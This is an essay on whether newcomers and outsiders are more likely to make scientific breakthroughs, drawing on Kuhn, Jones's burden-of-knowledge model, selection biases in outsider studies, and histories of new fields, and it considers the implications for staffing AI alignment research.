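# Do outsiders make a field's breakthroughs? The evidence, and what it implies for staffing AI alignment

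## The claim that new paradigms come from newcomers

Historians and sociologists of science have long asked whether the people who transform a science tend to be new to it. The best-known answer is Thomas Kuhn's claim, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), that the inventors of new paradigms have almost always been very young or very new to the field they changed. Here, a newcomer is anyone with little time in a field, whether a student starting a career there or a researcher arriving from another discipline. An outsider is someone whose training or earlier work lies mainly in another field. An amateur has no research post in the field and usually no research training in it.

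The claim matters for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The field is young, and its researchers still disagree about its basic questions and methods. If newcomers supply the ideas that settle such disagreements, its funders have a reason to look beyond machine learning specialists to people such as mathematicians, economists or philosophers.

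### What Kuhn wrote

For Kuhn, a paradigm is an achievement that a research community takes as its model. Members use the theories, methods and worked solutions that come with it to decide what to study next and how to judge the result. One of Kuhn's examples is Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, Kuhn used the word both for the whole set of shared commitments and, more narrowly, for the model solutions alone.

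In most research, which Kuhn called normal science, researchers solve puzzles inside the paradigm. They expect each puzzle to have a solution, and when they fail they blame themselves before the theory. They are often right to do so. For sixty years after Newton's original computation, his theory gave only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the earth. Some people proposed changing the inverse-square law of gravity, but nobody took them very seriously. In 1750 Clairaut showed that the mathematics was wrong and the law could stand.

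A crisis begins when an anomaly, a result that does not fit the paradigm, goes unexplained for so long or matters so much that specialists lose confidence in their rules. They try so many different fixes that few of them agree on what the paradigm is. The old theory may still turn out to explain the anomaly, or the community may leave the problem for a later generation. Kuhn's remark about newcomers applies only to the third outcome, in which somebody proposes a new paradigm and the community fights over whether to accept it.

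Kuhn made this claim on page 90 of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, near the end of chapter VIII. He wrote that a new paradigm often emerges all at once in the mind of someone "deeply immersed in crisis", and that the people who achieve this have almost always been "either very young or very new to the field whose paradigm they change". He thought the reason was obvious: people with little practice under the old rules more readily see that those rules no longer work and can conceive others.

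Kuhn was less confident in a footnote, where he conceded that the generalization about youth was a cliché, that a glance at lists of great contributions gave it only impressionistic support, and that it "badly needs systematic investigation". The only data he mentioned, from Harvey Lehman's *Age and Achievement* (1953), did not separate contributions that reconceived a field from other good work. The footnote covers only youth and offers no data on the other group in Kuhn's sentence, people very new to a field.

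Later in the book Kuhn softened "almost always" to "usually". He reserved "invariably" for a different condition, that the inventors had concentrated intensely on the problems that caused the crisis. Kuhn's newcomer therefore knows the field's worst problem well but has not spent a career working under its rules. Retellings tend to leave out this familiarity with the problem. Gary Taubes, a science journalist whom Farnam Street quotes, attached "invariably" to being young or new.

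Kuhn fits his own description. He was a graduate student in theoretical physics when a course for non-scientists introduced him to the history of science, which he later taught although he admitted he had never studied it systematically. He came up with the idea of a paradigm during a year among social scientists, whose open disagreements over fundamentals surprised him. Single cases like his are easy to find, which is part of the problem with the claim.

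In a preparadigmatic field, one that has never had a paradigm, members do not yet agree on basic questions, methods and standards. In optics before Newton, for example, several schools held rival theories of light, and each writer felt obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations. Kuhn thought that research in a crisis resembles research in such a field, except that the disagreements in a crisis are smaller and better defined. He also wrote that the beliefs guiding early schools may have to come from outside, from a current philosophy, another science or accident, which leaves plenty of room for outsiders. But the reason he gave on page 90, that newcomers are free from the established rules, is much weaker where no rules bind the whole field. Applying Kuhn's claim about newcomers to a preparadigmatic field therefore extends it and needs a further argument.

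### Three claims under one slogan

"Breakthroughs come from newcomers" can mean that newcomers make most of the breakthroughs, that a given newcomer is more likely to make one than a given insider, or that a field would gain by admitting more newcomers. People who cite Kuhn often switch between these claims without saying so, although each needs its own evidence.

The link between a group's share of the breakthroughs and its members' individual chances is the base rate, the group's share of all the people trying. Suppose newcomers are a share *n* of those working on a problem and make a share *s* of the breakthroughs. A newcomer's chance of success, divided by an insider's, is then

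[*s* / (1 − *s*)] ÷ [*n* / (1 − *n*)].

Newcomers' share of breakthroughs depends on how many newcomers there are, as well as on how likely each is to make one. If, hypothetically, newcomers are 75% of a field's researchers and make 60% of its breakthroughs, each newcomer is half as likely as an insider to make one. If they are 5% of the researchers and make 20% of the breakthroughs, each is nearly five times as likely as an insider to make one, even though insiders make most of them. A fast-growing field has many beginners, so we would expect many of its discoverers to be young even if youth gave no advantage.

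Kuhn moved from a claim about successes to a claim about individual chances in two consecutive sentences. His "almost always" describes a share of the successes. He then explained it by saying that people with little commitment to the old rules are particularly likely to see past them, which is a claim about each person's chances. Lists of great discoveries cannot connect the two claims because they leave out the failures. For example, people who wanted to amend the law of gravity before 1750 should be counted among the attempts, but they appear on no list of fundamental contributions.

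The same difficulty affects Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur*, a recent and well-argued essay making this case. Of about 200 winners of five prizes in computing and neuroscience, it picks out the 18 whose citations connect AI with brain science and reports that 14 of them had at least partly interdisciplinary training. Without knowing how common such training is among researchers in these fields, we can infer little from this figure about anyone's chances of making a breakthrough. Choosing winners whose citations connect two subjects also favors people who know both.

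Works in Progress counts as outsiders people from another discipline, people outside established institutions and people early in their careers. Its examples show how mixed that group is. Werner Heisenberg was a physicist of 25 when he developed the uncertainty principle, so he was young and in no sense from another field. Venki Ramakrishnan moved from physics to biology in his thirties and later shared in the discovery of the ribosome's structure. Einstein in 1905 had a physics education and a job in a patent office. Tu Youyou, who discovered the malaria drug artemisinin, had no postgraduate training and worked in a little-known state laboratory. An advantage that one of these people enjoyed need not extend to the others, and results for one group do not settle the matter for the rest. (How researchers measure outsider status is a subject for the next section.)

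Even if newcomers are more likely than insiders to produce a new paradigm, it doesn't follow that a field should recruit more of them. The people who enter a field despite the obstacles may be unusually able or determined, and later recruits may not be. Conversely, if insiders all attack a problem in the same way, a newcomer with worse odds may still add more than another insider would, because the newcomer's attempt doesn't duplicate anyone else's.

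Kuhn called scientific training narrow and rigid, and thought it badly designed to produce people who find fresh approaches, but he drew no lesson from this about recruitment. He thought a community could tolerate this rigidity so long as somebody proposed a candidate for a new paradigm when one was needed. In his view the rigidity even helped, since specialists who push a theory hard are the ones who discover where it fails. On this account, the newcomer depends on insiders to bring about the crisis that makes a new paradigm worth having.

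### Why being new might help

Kuhn's explanation is that young people and people from other fields are only weakly committed to the current rules. Lavoisier had paired the two groups earlier. In a passage that Nintil's *Age and science* reproduces, he observed with satisfaction that young people, and mathematicians and physicists who came to chemistry with a fresh mind, no longer believed in phlogiston, the substance that older chemists thought burning bodies gave off. But he was describing who accepts a new theory, not who invents one. Works in Progress adds a psychological explanation, the Einstellung effect, in which deep expertise can fix people on familiar solutions so that they miss better ones.

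If newcomers' advantage comes from weak commitment to a field's rules, it should appear in crises and be small or absent in normal science, when the rules still work and knowing them thoroughly helps.

Another explanation is that outsiders bring new methods. John Hopfield, a physicist who entered neuroscience in his forties with no formal training in biology, used tools from physics to show how a network of neurons could store and recall memories. On this explanation, outsiders would have an advantage over students trained in the field, who have no outside methods to bring. Their success would also depend on whether their methods suit the problem, so a physicist may be useful in one branch of biology but not in another.

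Newcomers may also have less to lose. A new paradigm can devalue work on which established researchers built their reputations, and Works in Progress remarks that few people in secure posts will bear the risks of an unpopular idea. But its best example, Peter Mitchell, was already an experienced researcher when he left the University of Edinburgh in the early 1960s. He set up a small laboratory in a manor house, where he developed the theory of how cells make energy that won him a Nobel Prize in 1978. His freedom came from leaving the institution, so this explanation concerns a person's position more than their experience.

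Some proposed advantages of newcomers apply only to the young. In *Middle-Aged Scientists are Most Potent*, the philosopher of science K. Brad Wray reports the common beliefs that young scientists are more creative and that they have more time and energy than older scientists, who sit on committees. Neither advantage would apply to an older newcomer, such as a chemist who takes up economics at fifty.

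### The burden of knowledge

The main reason to expect the opposite comes from economics. Benjamin Jones's *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2009) argues that each generation must study to reach a field's frontier, and that this takes longer as results accumulate. Researchers can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for original work, or by specializing more narrowly, which makes them need collaborators.

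Jones looked for both responses in American patents from 1975 to 1999, and found both:

- Among inventors whose first recorded patent came between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at that patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade.
- The average team grew from 1.73 inventors to 2.33.
- Inventors working alone became less likely to switch technical field between one patent and the next, by about 6% per decade.

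Jones took the ages from public birth records. He could match only a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and he cautioned that those he matched were not a random sample.

His comparison across fields gave a less expected result. Teams were larger in fields with more prior knowledge behind each patent, averaging 2.91 people for drugs against 1.41 for amusement devices. Yet first-time inventors were about 29 years old nearly everywhere. Jones's model accounts for this as follows. Let *D* be the depth of knowledge in a field and *b* the breadth of it that one person masters. The cost of that person's education is (*bD*)^*ε*, where *ε* is a positive constant. People choose fields freely, so they crowd into the attractive ones until expected lifetime income is equal across all of them, and at that point everyone in a generation buys the same amount of education, *E*. It follows that

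*b* = *E*^(1/*ε*) / *D*.

In a field twice as deep, each person masters half the breadth. An invention needs all of the underlying knowledge, so if each person masters a fraction *b* of the breadth, the team needs about 1/*b* members. Greater depth therefore leads people to specialize more narrowly and work in bigger teams, but hardly delays when they start.

In Jones's model, innovators choose a field once, at the outset, so no one changes fields. Still, the model fairly clearly implies that anyone who did would need a second education. In the patent data, inventors were more likely to have switched fields when more time had passed since their last patent. Jones suggested that they needed the time to retrain.

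The two arguments therefore conflict most over mature fields. If Kuhn is right about commitment, newcomers should do best in a mature field in crisis, because insiders there have the most to unlearn. If the burden of knowledge matters more, newcomers should do worst in those fields, their record should decline over the decades, and outsiders should contribute mainly on teams that include insiders. Both effects are smaller in a young field, where there is less to learn and less to unlearn.

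But patents are a poor test of Kuhn's claim, because very few of them overturn a field's ideas. Experience could help people make ordinary inventions and still make it harder for them to rethink a field. Nautilus' *Is This Why Science Advances One Funeral at a Time* reports roughly this pattern in a study of more than 12 million scientists. As they aged, their work became less disruptive, but they became better able to connect ideas in new ways.

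*Against the Burden of Knowledge*, a forum post, grants that the world knows far more than it used to, but argues that new discoveries often replace old knowledge, so later researchers don't need to learn it. Astronomers once needed a working lifetime to master the Ptolemaic system. After Copernicus put the sun at the centre, his successors could improve the new model without learning the old one. The post also proposes another cause for ageing researchers and growing teams, which is that academic institutions favour established people and cautious projects. Jones's trends alone cannot rule that out. Jones partly agreed about paradigms, allowing in his closing pages that a Kuhnian revolution might simplify what the next generation has to learn.

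In a reply that seems decisive to me, a commenter on the post argued that the relief comes to people who arrive after the revolution, while the person who builds the new model has to know the old one well enough to show why the new one is better.

Kuhn's conditions for accepting a new paradigm suggest that even a newcomer must know the old one. The new paradigm must solve a recognized problem that the old one could not, and it must preserve much of what the old one achieved. Copernicus complained in detail about the inconsistencies of earlier astronomers, which he could hardly have done without studying them.

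The burden may also vary with the period. In a 2011 interview with the Kellogg School of Management, the economist Bruce Weinberg framed the question as how much old knowledge a scientist needs to contribute. Physicists in the early twentieth century cited mostly recent work, so knowing the older literature gave their elders little advantage, which may be one reason the young did so well. Physicists now cite older studies more, so Weinberg thought experience might count for more. Citations are an imperfect guide to how much old knowledge physicists need, since they show only what authors chose to acknowledge and omit what they absorbed from textbooks.

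## How studies define an outsider and how selection biases their results

Researchers have defined "outsider" in at least six ways, and the same scientist can be an outsider by some definitions and an insider by others. Whether the evidence favours Kuhn's newcomers or Jones's long-trained specialists therefore depends partly on the definition used.

### Who counts as an outsider

*Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) used two definitions of an outsider. It studied InnoCentive, a company that published problems from firms' research laboratories and offered prizes for solutions. The first definition, technical marginality, was the distance between a problem and the solver's own expertise, as rated by the solver. The second, social marginality, was a person's distance from the established centre of their own profession. The study used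 being a woman as a proxy for social marginality, because earlier research had found that the natural sciences tended to keep women out of their inner circles.

Publication databases allow other definitions. Hill, Yin and colleagues, in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured how far each paper departed from its author's work of the previous three years, which they called pivot size. They also recorded career age, the number of years since a person's first publication. *Beginner's Charm* (2025), a study of research teams, counts only authors with no earlier publication as beginners. *The Social Abduction of Science* (2021) describes insiders by their advanced degrees, the department that employs them and the journals they regularly publish in. The paper points out that, by this standard, every insider in one field is an outsider in others. Writers on amateurs usually go by whether a person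 had a research post.

Suppose a physicist who has published in physics for ten years writes her first biology paper. The table shows whether she counts as an outsider under each definition, at that point and five years later.

| Definition | What the study records | Her first biology paper | After five years of biology papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated distance from the problem | Her own answer on a scale | Probably an outsider, unless she sees the problem as physics | Probably an insider |
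| Distance from her own earlier papers | How far the journals she cites differ from those she cited recently | An outsider, unless she cites mostly physics | An insider |
| First degree or doctorate | The subject of the degree | An outsider | Still an outsider |
| Years since first publication | The date of her first paper in any field | Not a newcomer, with ten years' experience | Not a newcomer, with fifteen |
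| Lack of a research post | Her job and employer | An insider if any research post counts, an outsider if it must be in biology | Depends on whether a biology department has hired her |
| Social exclusion | Sex, rank or standing of employer | An outsider because she is a woman, as she already was in physics | No change |

A study that defines outsiders by their degrees could credit a researcher with an outsider's breakthrough twenty years after she changed fields, while a study that uses recent publications would have reclassified her as an insider after three. Neither definition is wrong, but the first measures her training and the second measures her recent work.

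Even measures that sound alike can give different results. *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise* (2019) separates three ways in which a paper's authors can be unusual. One author may have published in an unusual mix of journals (career novelty), the team may combine people who publish in distant journals (team novelty), or the authors may publish for an audience far from their own background (expedition novelty). Our physicist has published only in physics, so she has little career novelty, but her biology paper counts as expedition novelty. In biomedicine and physics, expedition novelty was more strongly associated with hit papers (those among the most cited in their field and year) than the other two were, but patents showed a different pattern.

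This finding may be compatible with the "pivot penalty" in Hill and colleagues' title, despite seeming to contradict it, because pivot size depends on the literature a paper cites and expedition novelty depends on where the paper appears. A physicist's paper that explains a familiar method to biologists but cites mostly physics can have high expedition novelty and a small pivot.

Some studies classify papers instead of people. *Innovations are disproportionately likely in the periphery* maps more than 6,000 documents in evolutionary medicine as a network based on the references they share. New language that persisted in the field was disproportionately likely to first appear at the network's edge. A lifelong specialist could have written any of the papers at the edge, so the result is evidence about unusual topics but offers little evidence about outsiders.

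### What counts as a breakthrough

Outcomes vary just as much. Suppose that the physicist's paper uses a standard method from physics to settle a question that had defeated biologists.

| Definition | How a study applies it | Is her paper a breakthrough? |
|---|---|---|
| Solved problem | Someone sets the requirements in advance and checks whether the solution meets them | Yes, at once |
| Citations | The paper is in the top 5% or 10% of its field and year | Yes, if enough researchers use it |
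| Disruption | Later papers cite the work without citing what it built on | Yes if biologists cite it alone, no if they also cite the physics behind it |
| Expert list | Specialists name the major discoveries | Perhaps, once its importance is clear |
| Prize | A committee chooses a winner | Perhaps, but strong rivals may take the prize |

A citation threshold is a loose definition of a breakthrough. Hill and colleagues started with 45.2 million papers and counted the top 5% in each field and year as hits, which gives more than two million. Very few of those can be new paradigms in Kuhn's sense. Prizes are much scarcer, and there are usually more equally good candidates than awards. Tian (2025), in *The distinctive innovation patterns and network embeddedness of scientific prizewinners*, calls this the 41st chair problem and compares winners with non-winners whose output and impact were similar.

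Reference works largely agree on which scientists are eminent. *Abstracts 1-199* summarizes a 1984 study in which Simonton rated the eminence of 2,026 scientists in 23 ways, using histories, encyclopedias and biographical dictionaries. Combined, the ratings had a reliability of 0.78, and they correlated with citation counts. They were somewhat less reliable for scientists born more recently. However, the works may agree partly because their compilers read one another, and a scientist's fame doesn't show which of their works changed a field.

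Measures of a paper's originality can disagree. Among the 41 million articles from 1965 to 2020 analysed in *Innovation by Displacement* (2025), those that cited widely separated fields tended to score lower on disruption. If outsiders tend to write papers that connect distant fields, they will score well in a study that measures novelty by unusual connections and worse in one that measures disruption. The paper also examines ten discoveries nominated by experts, including the 1985 work on carbon by Kroto and colleagues, and reports that disruption identified them better than novelty did. Ten famous successes are too few to settle which measure is better.

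Breakthroughs also differ in kind. *Sources of Scientific Innovation*, a commentary on an article by Simonton, distinguishes radical revolutions such as Darwin's, technical revolutions such as Einstein's, controversial innovations such as Semmelweis's theory of childbed fever, and conservative innovations such as vitalist doctrines in biology. Different biographical traits predict who starts each kind. A study that pools them could find no overall effect of being an outsider even if outsiders were more likely to start one kind and less likely to start another.

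### The base-rate error

After fixing both definitions, a study still has to count the people who failed. Suppose 100 insiders each have a 2% chance of making a breakthrough and 1,000 outsiders each have a 0.5% chance. We would expect insiders to make two breakthroughs and outsiders to make five. Outsiders would then make 71% of the breakthroughs, even though each outsider is only a quarter as likely as an insider to make one. The formula in the previous section gives the same ratio: (5/2) ÷ (1,000/100) = 1/4.

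A historian who traced the seven discoveries could correctly report that most came from outsiders. But a university that therefore replaced its 100 insiders with 100 outsiders would cut its expected breakthroughs from 2 to 0.5. An organization that could put a problem to all 1,000 outsiders at little cost, through an open contest, would still have good reason to do so.

Whether a group appears to have an advantage also depends on who counts as having tried. Among the InnoCentive participants whose sex Jeppesen and Lakhani could determine, women were 15.6% of those who opened a problem, 11.4% of those who submitted a solution, and 15.2% of the winners (9 of 59). Women were therefore about 1.4 times as likely as men to win among those who submitted, but about equally likely among everyone who opened a problem. Neither ratio is precise, because only nine of the winners were women.

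### Who and what goes missing

Studies exaggerate outsiders' chances when outsiders' failures go unrecorded. An insider who fails to solve a problem usually still has a post and a list of papers, so a later researcher can count the failure. An outsider who fails may publish nothing in the field. Suppose that 800 of the unsuccessful outsiders in the example above leave no trace. A researcher would then find five successes among 200 outsiders, a rate of 2.5%, and outsiders would appear to do better than insiders.

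This selection effect is a case of survivorship bias, which arises when we study only the cases that got through some process of elimination. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied damage to aircraft in the Second World War. Only planes that had returned could be inspected, so their holes showed where a plane could be hit and survive.

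Richard Feynman's work in biology is a rare recorded example of an outsider's failure. *The Social Abduction of Science* recounts how he spoiled an experiment by using ribosomes that had become contaminated after too long in a refrigerator. He concluded that he wasn't a good biologist. We know this because Feynman was already famous for physics and told the story himself. The same paper also credits his outsider status with letting him see the parts of molecular biology as building blocks for physical construction. That part of the story supports Kuhn's view.

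Large databases have the same gap. Hill and colleagues needed earlier papers for comparison, so they included only people with at least five works, which excludes those who tried research briefly and gave up. Their data also omit moves to a new field that never led to a paper. These omissions probably make people who move look more successful than they are. The study still found a penalty for moving, so the true penalty may well be larger.

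Researchers can sometimes check which way the people missing from their data bias a result, though histories of discovery rarely allow this. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) follows machine-learning researchers through the rise of deep learning and reports that those who did not adapt lost impact. The number of researchers it could observe fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015, as many stopped publishing at the two conferences it tracked. Those who dropped out had weak earlier records, however much they had adapted. This suggests that the penalty for not adapting did not appear merely because people who adapted and failed were especially likely to drop out.

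Outsiders who enter a field despite the obstacles may be unusually able, so their record may overstate what the field would gain by recruiting ordinary outsiders. They may also be unusually secure professionally. In *Who moves to the methodological edge*, Koppman and Leahey (2019) expected high-status scholars to be more willing to use unconventional methods, because their standing protects them if colleagues disapprove. If they are right, in a simple comparison the unconventional method would get credit for success that comes partly from the scholar's status.

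Jeppesen and Lakhani suggested that women at InnoCentive might also select themselves by submitting only solutions they were very sure of. Consistent with this, women made up a smaller share of the people who submitted solutions than of those who opened a problem. Their higher success rate per submission could then come from caution as well as from a different way of seeing the problem. The study used a statistical model that first estimates who submits and then adjusts the estimate of who wins. But the first step could not include distance from the problem, because the survey that asked about it went only to people who had submitted a solution.

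Selection can also bias results against outsiders. Some people leave a field because they are doing badly there, and in a comparison that ignores this, a weakness they already had would look like an effect of the move.

Firms had already tried and failed to solve most of the problems they sent to InnoCentive, in some cases for years. Suppose a firm has 100 problems. Its staff can solve 30 of them, and outsiders can solve 30% of any set they are given. The firm keeps the 30 its staff can solve and publishes the other 70. Outsiders solve 21 of these and the staff none, although the two groups would do equally well on the full 100. Comparing insiders and outsiders on leftover problems therefore exaggerates outsiders' general ability, though it correctly shows that outsiders are useful where insiders are stuck.

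The same selection affects comparisons among outside solvers. Those closest to the field are likely to know the methods that have already failed, so distance from the field will seem more valuable than it would on a fresh problem. Jeppesen and Lakhani also conceded that firms might prefer solutions that looked unlike their own attempts. Solvers succeeded on 49 of the 166 problems, but the selection probably lowered that share by leaving out easier problems.

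Studies that classify people by their final field or department understate outsiders' share of breakthroughs, because outsiders can become insiders. A physicist whose paper starts a new branch of biology may spend the rest of her career in it. Biology will eventually be the field she publishes in most, which is what Hill and colleagues record for each researcher. A later survey of leading biologists may list her as a founder without mentioning that she trained in physics.

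Biographical studies can exaggerate the advantage of outsiders for two reasons. The first is that they can define an outsider too loosely. *Robert Park's Marginal Man*, a history of the sociological idea of the marginal person, lists about ten studies that credited innovations in fields such as bacteriology, molecular biology and radio astronomy to scientists who were "in various ways" marginal. If each of six definitions of an outsider fitted a fifth of all scientists, independently of the others, 74% of scientists would meet at least one. A biographer who looks for something marginal in a great scientist's life will usually find it. The second reason is that nobody can have trained in a new field, so its founders must have come from elsewhere.

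According to the same history, a 1983 study by Gieryn and Hirsh compared marginal scientists in X-ray astronomy with others in the field and found the marginal ones no more likely to innovate. This is stronger evidence than another success story because it compares rates, although critics disputed how Gieryn and Hirsh had measured marginality.

People are more likely to retell a breakthrough if an outsider made it, because it is more surprising. Jeppesen and Lakhani open their paper with John Harrison, a Yorkshire carpenter and clockmaker who solved the problem of finding longitude at sea. Parliament had offered up to £20,000 for a solution in 1714, and Isaac Newton had insisted that only astronomy could supply one, but Harrison used a clock. An unknown who proves Newton wrong makes a more surprising story than an astronomer who makes a better star chart. The prize also drew many other proposals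 from people of diverse backgrounds, but few people retell their failures because they make poor stories. Harrison is also an awkward example of an outsider, because he was an outsider to astronomy but solved the problem with his own trade.

Such stories can affect what researchers do next. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) simulated scientists who learned from whatever appeared successful. They converged on similar strategies, and their theories ended up less successful. The model doesn't cover hiring, but a funder who chose staff for their resemblance to famous discoverers would be learning from the same kind of incomplete evidence.

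### What an unbiased study would need

A fair comparison would start with a list of everyone who tried, drawn up before anyone knew who would succeed. InnoCentive's database came unusually close because it recorded everyone who opened a problem. But Jeppesen and Lakhani had to rely on a survey to measure people's distance from the problem, and 64.4% of winners answered it, compared with only 30.1% of other submitters. This gap does not by itself favour outsiders, but it would if unsuccessful outsiders were less likely to reply than unsuccessful insiders. The study could not check this directly because it had no distance ratings for people who didn't answer.

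The study would also need a measure of ability from before people entered the field, because their later papers and prizes may result from the move. Comparing a researcher's work in a new field with their work in the old one avoids some of this difficulty, but it leaves out people who never move. Assigning people to problems at random would be ideal, but this is seldom possible with whole careers.

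Finally, someone would have to judge the results without knowing who produced them. Citations and prizes don't meet this condition because they depend on how colleagues receive a person's work. *Marginalized and Overlooked* (Cheng and Weinberg, 2021) studied whether innovators' demographic characteristics affect how others adopt their ideas. If scientists neglect good work by people on the margins, citation studies understate what those people achieve. By contrast, InnoCentive's client firms chose winners without knowing their names.

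Blind judging works best when a firm can state in advance what a solution must do. A new paradigm often changes how a field judges its work, so no one can write the requirements beforehand. The fairest comparisons of insiders and outsiders are therefore likely to involve well-defined problems, not the kind of revolution Kuhn described.

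## Histories of new scientific fields and the people who started them

Scientific revolutions are too rare for anyone to learn much about them from contests. Historians can study them directly by asking who started a new field, where those people had trained and why they changed fields. This work provides the most convincing account of how methods pass from one field to another, but it is weaker evidence about outsiders' chances, because most of it begins with fields that succeeded.

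### Doctors, chemists and the origins of bacteriology

The sociologist Joseph Ben-David published an influential early study, *Roles and Innovations in Medicine*, in 1960. Jeppesen and Lakhani quote a sentence from its first page, which says that inventions are "usually made by outsiders", people who do not work in the occupation the invention affects and so are free of its customs. Ben-David's own cases fit this claim only loosely.

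Ben-David examined bacteriology and psychoanalysis. Louis Pasteur, a chemist, began studying microbes through problems in French industry, including spoiled fermentations and diseased silkworms. Robert Koch was a district physician in a small Prussian town when he worked out the life cycle of the anthrax bacillus in 1876. Sigmund Freud did research in a physiology laboratory in Vienna until poor prospects and lack of money led him to practice medicine. Only Pasteur was an outsider to medicine by training, since Koch and Freud had medical degrees and treated patients.

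They all worked between research and practice, and Ben-David called such people role hybrids. Practising doctors met problems that academic researchers had little reason to study, but most doctors had neither the methods nor the incentive to investigate them. A trained researcher who had to deal with practical problems had both. He also had a personal motive, because turning practical work into a science would let him go on being a scientist.

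Ben-David's explanation differs from Kuhn's, in which newcomers benefit from having absorbed little of a field's rules. Ben-David's innovators have thoroughly learned the rules of another occupation and apply them where nobody has before. If Ben-David is right, a beginner with no earlier training lacks this advantage.

### How physiology entered philosophy

Ben-David and Collins (1966), in *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, turned this observation into a theory, with experimental psychology as the test case. They noted that the field's ideas were available long before it became a discipline. Gustav Fechner, a former professor of physics, published his measurements of sensation in 1860, and writers in Britain and France also wanted a science of the mind. Yet a continuous line of teachers and students in experimental psychology first formed in Germany. Ben-David and Collins thought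 the academic job market explained why.

German universities competed for scholars, and each usually had one full professor in a subject. In the mid-nineteenth century, many of them separated physiology from anatomy and created chairs for it. Fairly young men filled these chairs and stayed in them, so by about 1870 a physiologist starting his career could expect to wait a long time for one. Philosophy had more chairs, but its prestige had fallen as the natural sciences rose, so a physiologist who took a post there lost some standing.

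A physiologist who moved into philosophy could give up his old identity and become a philosopher like his new colleagues, or keep it by applying the methods of physiology to philosophical questions. Those who kept it became a new kind of scholar, the experimental psychologist. Ben-David and Collins called this role hybridization, in which people trained in one scientific role move to another and apply the first role's methods, and a new field forms around the combination.

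Wilhelm Wundt's career is the main example. He began teaching at Heidelberg in 1857 and worked for some years as an assistant to the physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz. When Helmholtz left for Berlin in 1871, Wundt did not get the vacant chair. He accepted a chair of philosophy at Zurich in 1874, after 17 years without a full professorship, and moved to another at Leipzig a year later. The laboratory he opened there in 1879 drew students from Europe and America, and several of the Americans went home to found laboratories of their own.

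Ben-David and Collins distinguished role hybridization, which creates a new occupation, from idea hybridization, in which someone combines ideas from two fields without creating one. Fechner fits the second description well. He applied physics to a philosophical question and produced results that psychologists still use, but he trained no successors. Wundt's students, by contrast, could learn a set of procedures, publish the results and hope to make a living as the same kind of scholar as their teacher. The distinction matters because good ideas often pass between fields without anyone following them up.

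The comparison with Britain and France is the strongest part of the study, because the ideas existed in both countries but the discipline did not develop there. In Britain, Francis Galton measured mental differences between people, but he lived on private means and had no university post in which to train successors. British universities also had no surplus of physiologists with reason to seek chairs in philosophy. In France, an established scholar could take up psychology without changing his profession, because his standing depended more on belonging to a general intellectual elite than on his place in one discipline. People in both countries did original work on the mind but had less need to make a separate career of it.

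Three countries is still a small sample. Germany also had more universities with research laboratories than Britain or France, and more students who came to learn research. Either difference could explain much of its lead, even if blocked careers played no part.

Another difficulty is that Wundt was already calling for an experimental psychology in essays published between 1858 and 1862, about a decade before Helmholtz's chair became vacant. Losing that chair therefore cannot have caused his interest in the subject. Ben-David and Collins could reply that they set out to explain why the subject grew, not who first thought of it. This is a good reply, because moving to philosophy gave Wundt a laboratory and students, but it leaves little support for their claim that Wundt, as an ex-physiologist, was protecting his status.

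Most of the other German founders of psychology started in philosophy, rather than moving into it from physiology as Wundt did. Carl Stumpf, Georg Elias Müller and Hermann Ebbinghaus all had doctorates in philosophy and adopted experimental methods from within that field. The theory can treat them as followers who took up a role Wundt had created, but then its claim that physiologists moved into philosophy rests largely on Wundt's case.

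The historian Dorothy Ross disputed the account in the same journal in 1967, and Kurt Danziger and Mitchell Ash later stressed how long German experimental psychologists remained philosophers. Wundt himself wrote large works on logic and ethics, and in 1913 he argued against separating psychology from philosophy. That year, 107 philosophy teachers in the German-speaking countries signed a declaration against giving philosophy chairs to experimental psychologists. So the newcomers brought a method that their hosts thought foreign, but the separate profession that Ben-David and Collins described developed faster in the United States, where growing universities could create posts for it.

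The strongest part of their argument is the link between a new method and a job in which to practise it. The claim that blocked careers drive innovation is much less secure. Testing it would require following all the German physiologists who were waiting for professorships around 1870, including those who kept waiting and those who moved to philosophy and wrote nothing of note.

### Crystals and radio waves

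In the 1970s, sociologists studied smaller fields, which they called specialties. Jeppesen and Lakhani write that major innovators tended to be marginal to the field they changed, citing John Law's 1973 study of protein crystallography, Ben-David on medicine, and Nicholas Mullins on the physicists and others who founded molecular biology. Whether that is true of protein crystallography depends on which field we mean.

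Protein crystallographers pass X-rays through a protein crystal and use the scattered rays to work out how its atoms are arranged. The physicists William and Lawrence Bragg had developed the method on simple substances such as salt. In 1934 J. D. Bernal, who had worked in William Bragg's laboratory, and the chemist Dorothy Crowfoot (later Hodgkin) took the first detailed X-ray photographs of a protein crystal, the digestive enzyme pepsin. They had to keep the crystal wet, because drying destroyed its order.

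To a biochemist these people were outsiders, but within X-ray crystallography they were well-trained specialists who had chosen an unusually difficult material. Law described the field as a specialty based on a technique. Its members shared a method more than a theory or a subject, and they looked for new substances to use it on. They succeeded by following the rules of crystallography very patiently, and had no need to doubt them. Max Perutz began to study haemoglobin in 1937, and he and John Kendrew did not have the first protein structures until the late 1950s.

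The crystallographers also depended on the field they had entered. The pepsin crystals came from John Philpot, who had grown them while working in Uppsala, and crystallographers who could not purify proteins needed colleagues to do it for them. This fits the burden-of-knowledge prediction that outsiders will contribute mainly by working with insiders. It also makes it hard to tell how much of their success came from being outsiders.

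Engineers and physicists from outside astronomy started radio astronomy. In the early 1930s Karl Jansky, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, was investigating static on long-distance radio links when he found that some of it came from the Milky Way. Few astronomers followed this up. Grote Reber, another radio engineer, did the most with the discovery before the Second World War. He built a dish beside his house in Illinois in 1937 and mapped the radio sky in his spare time. In Britain the subject grew out of wartime radar. J. S. Hey discovered in 1942 that radio noise from the sun was interfering with army radar sets, and after the war the physicists Martin Ryle at Cambridge and Bernard Lovell at Manchester set up research groups with surplus military equipment.

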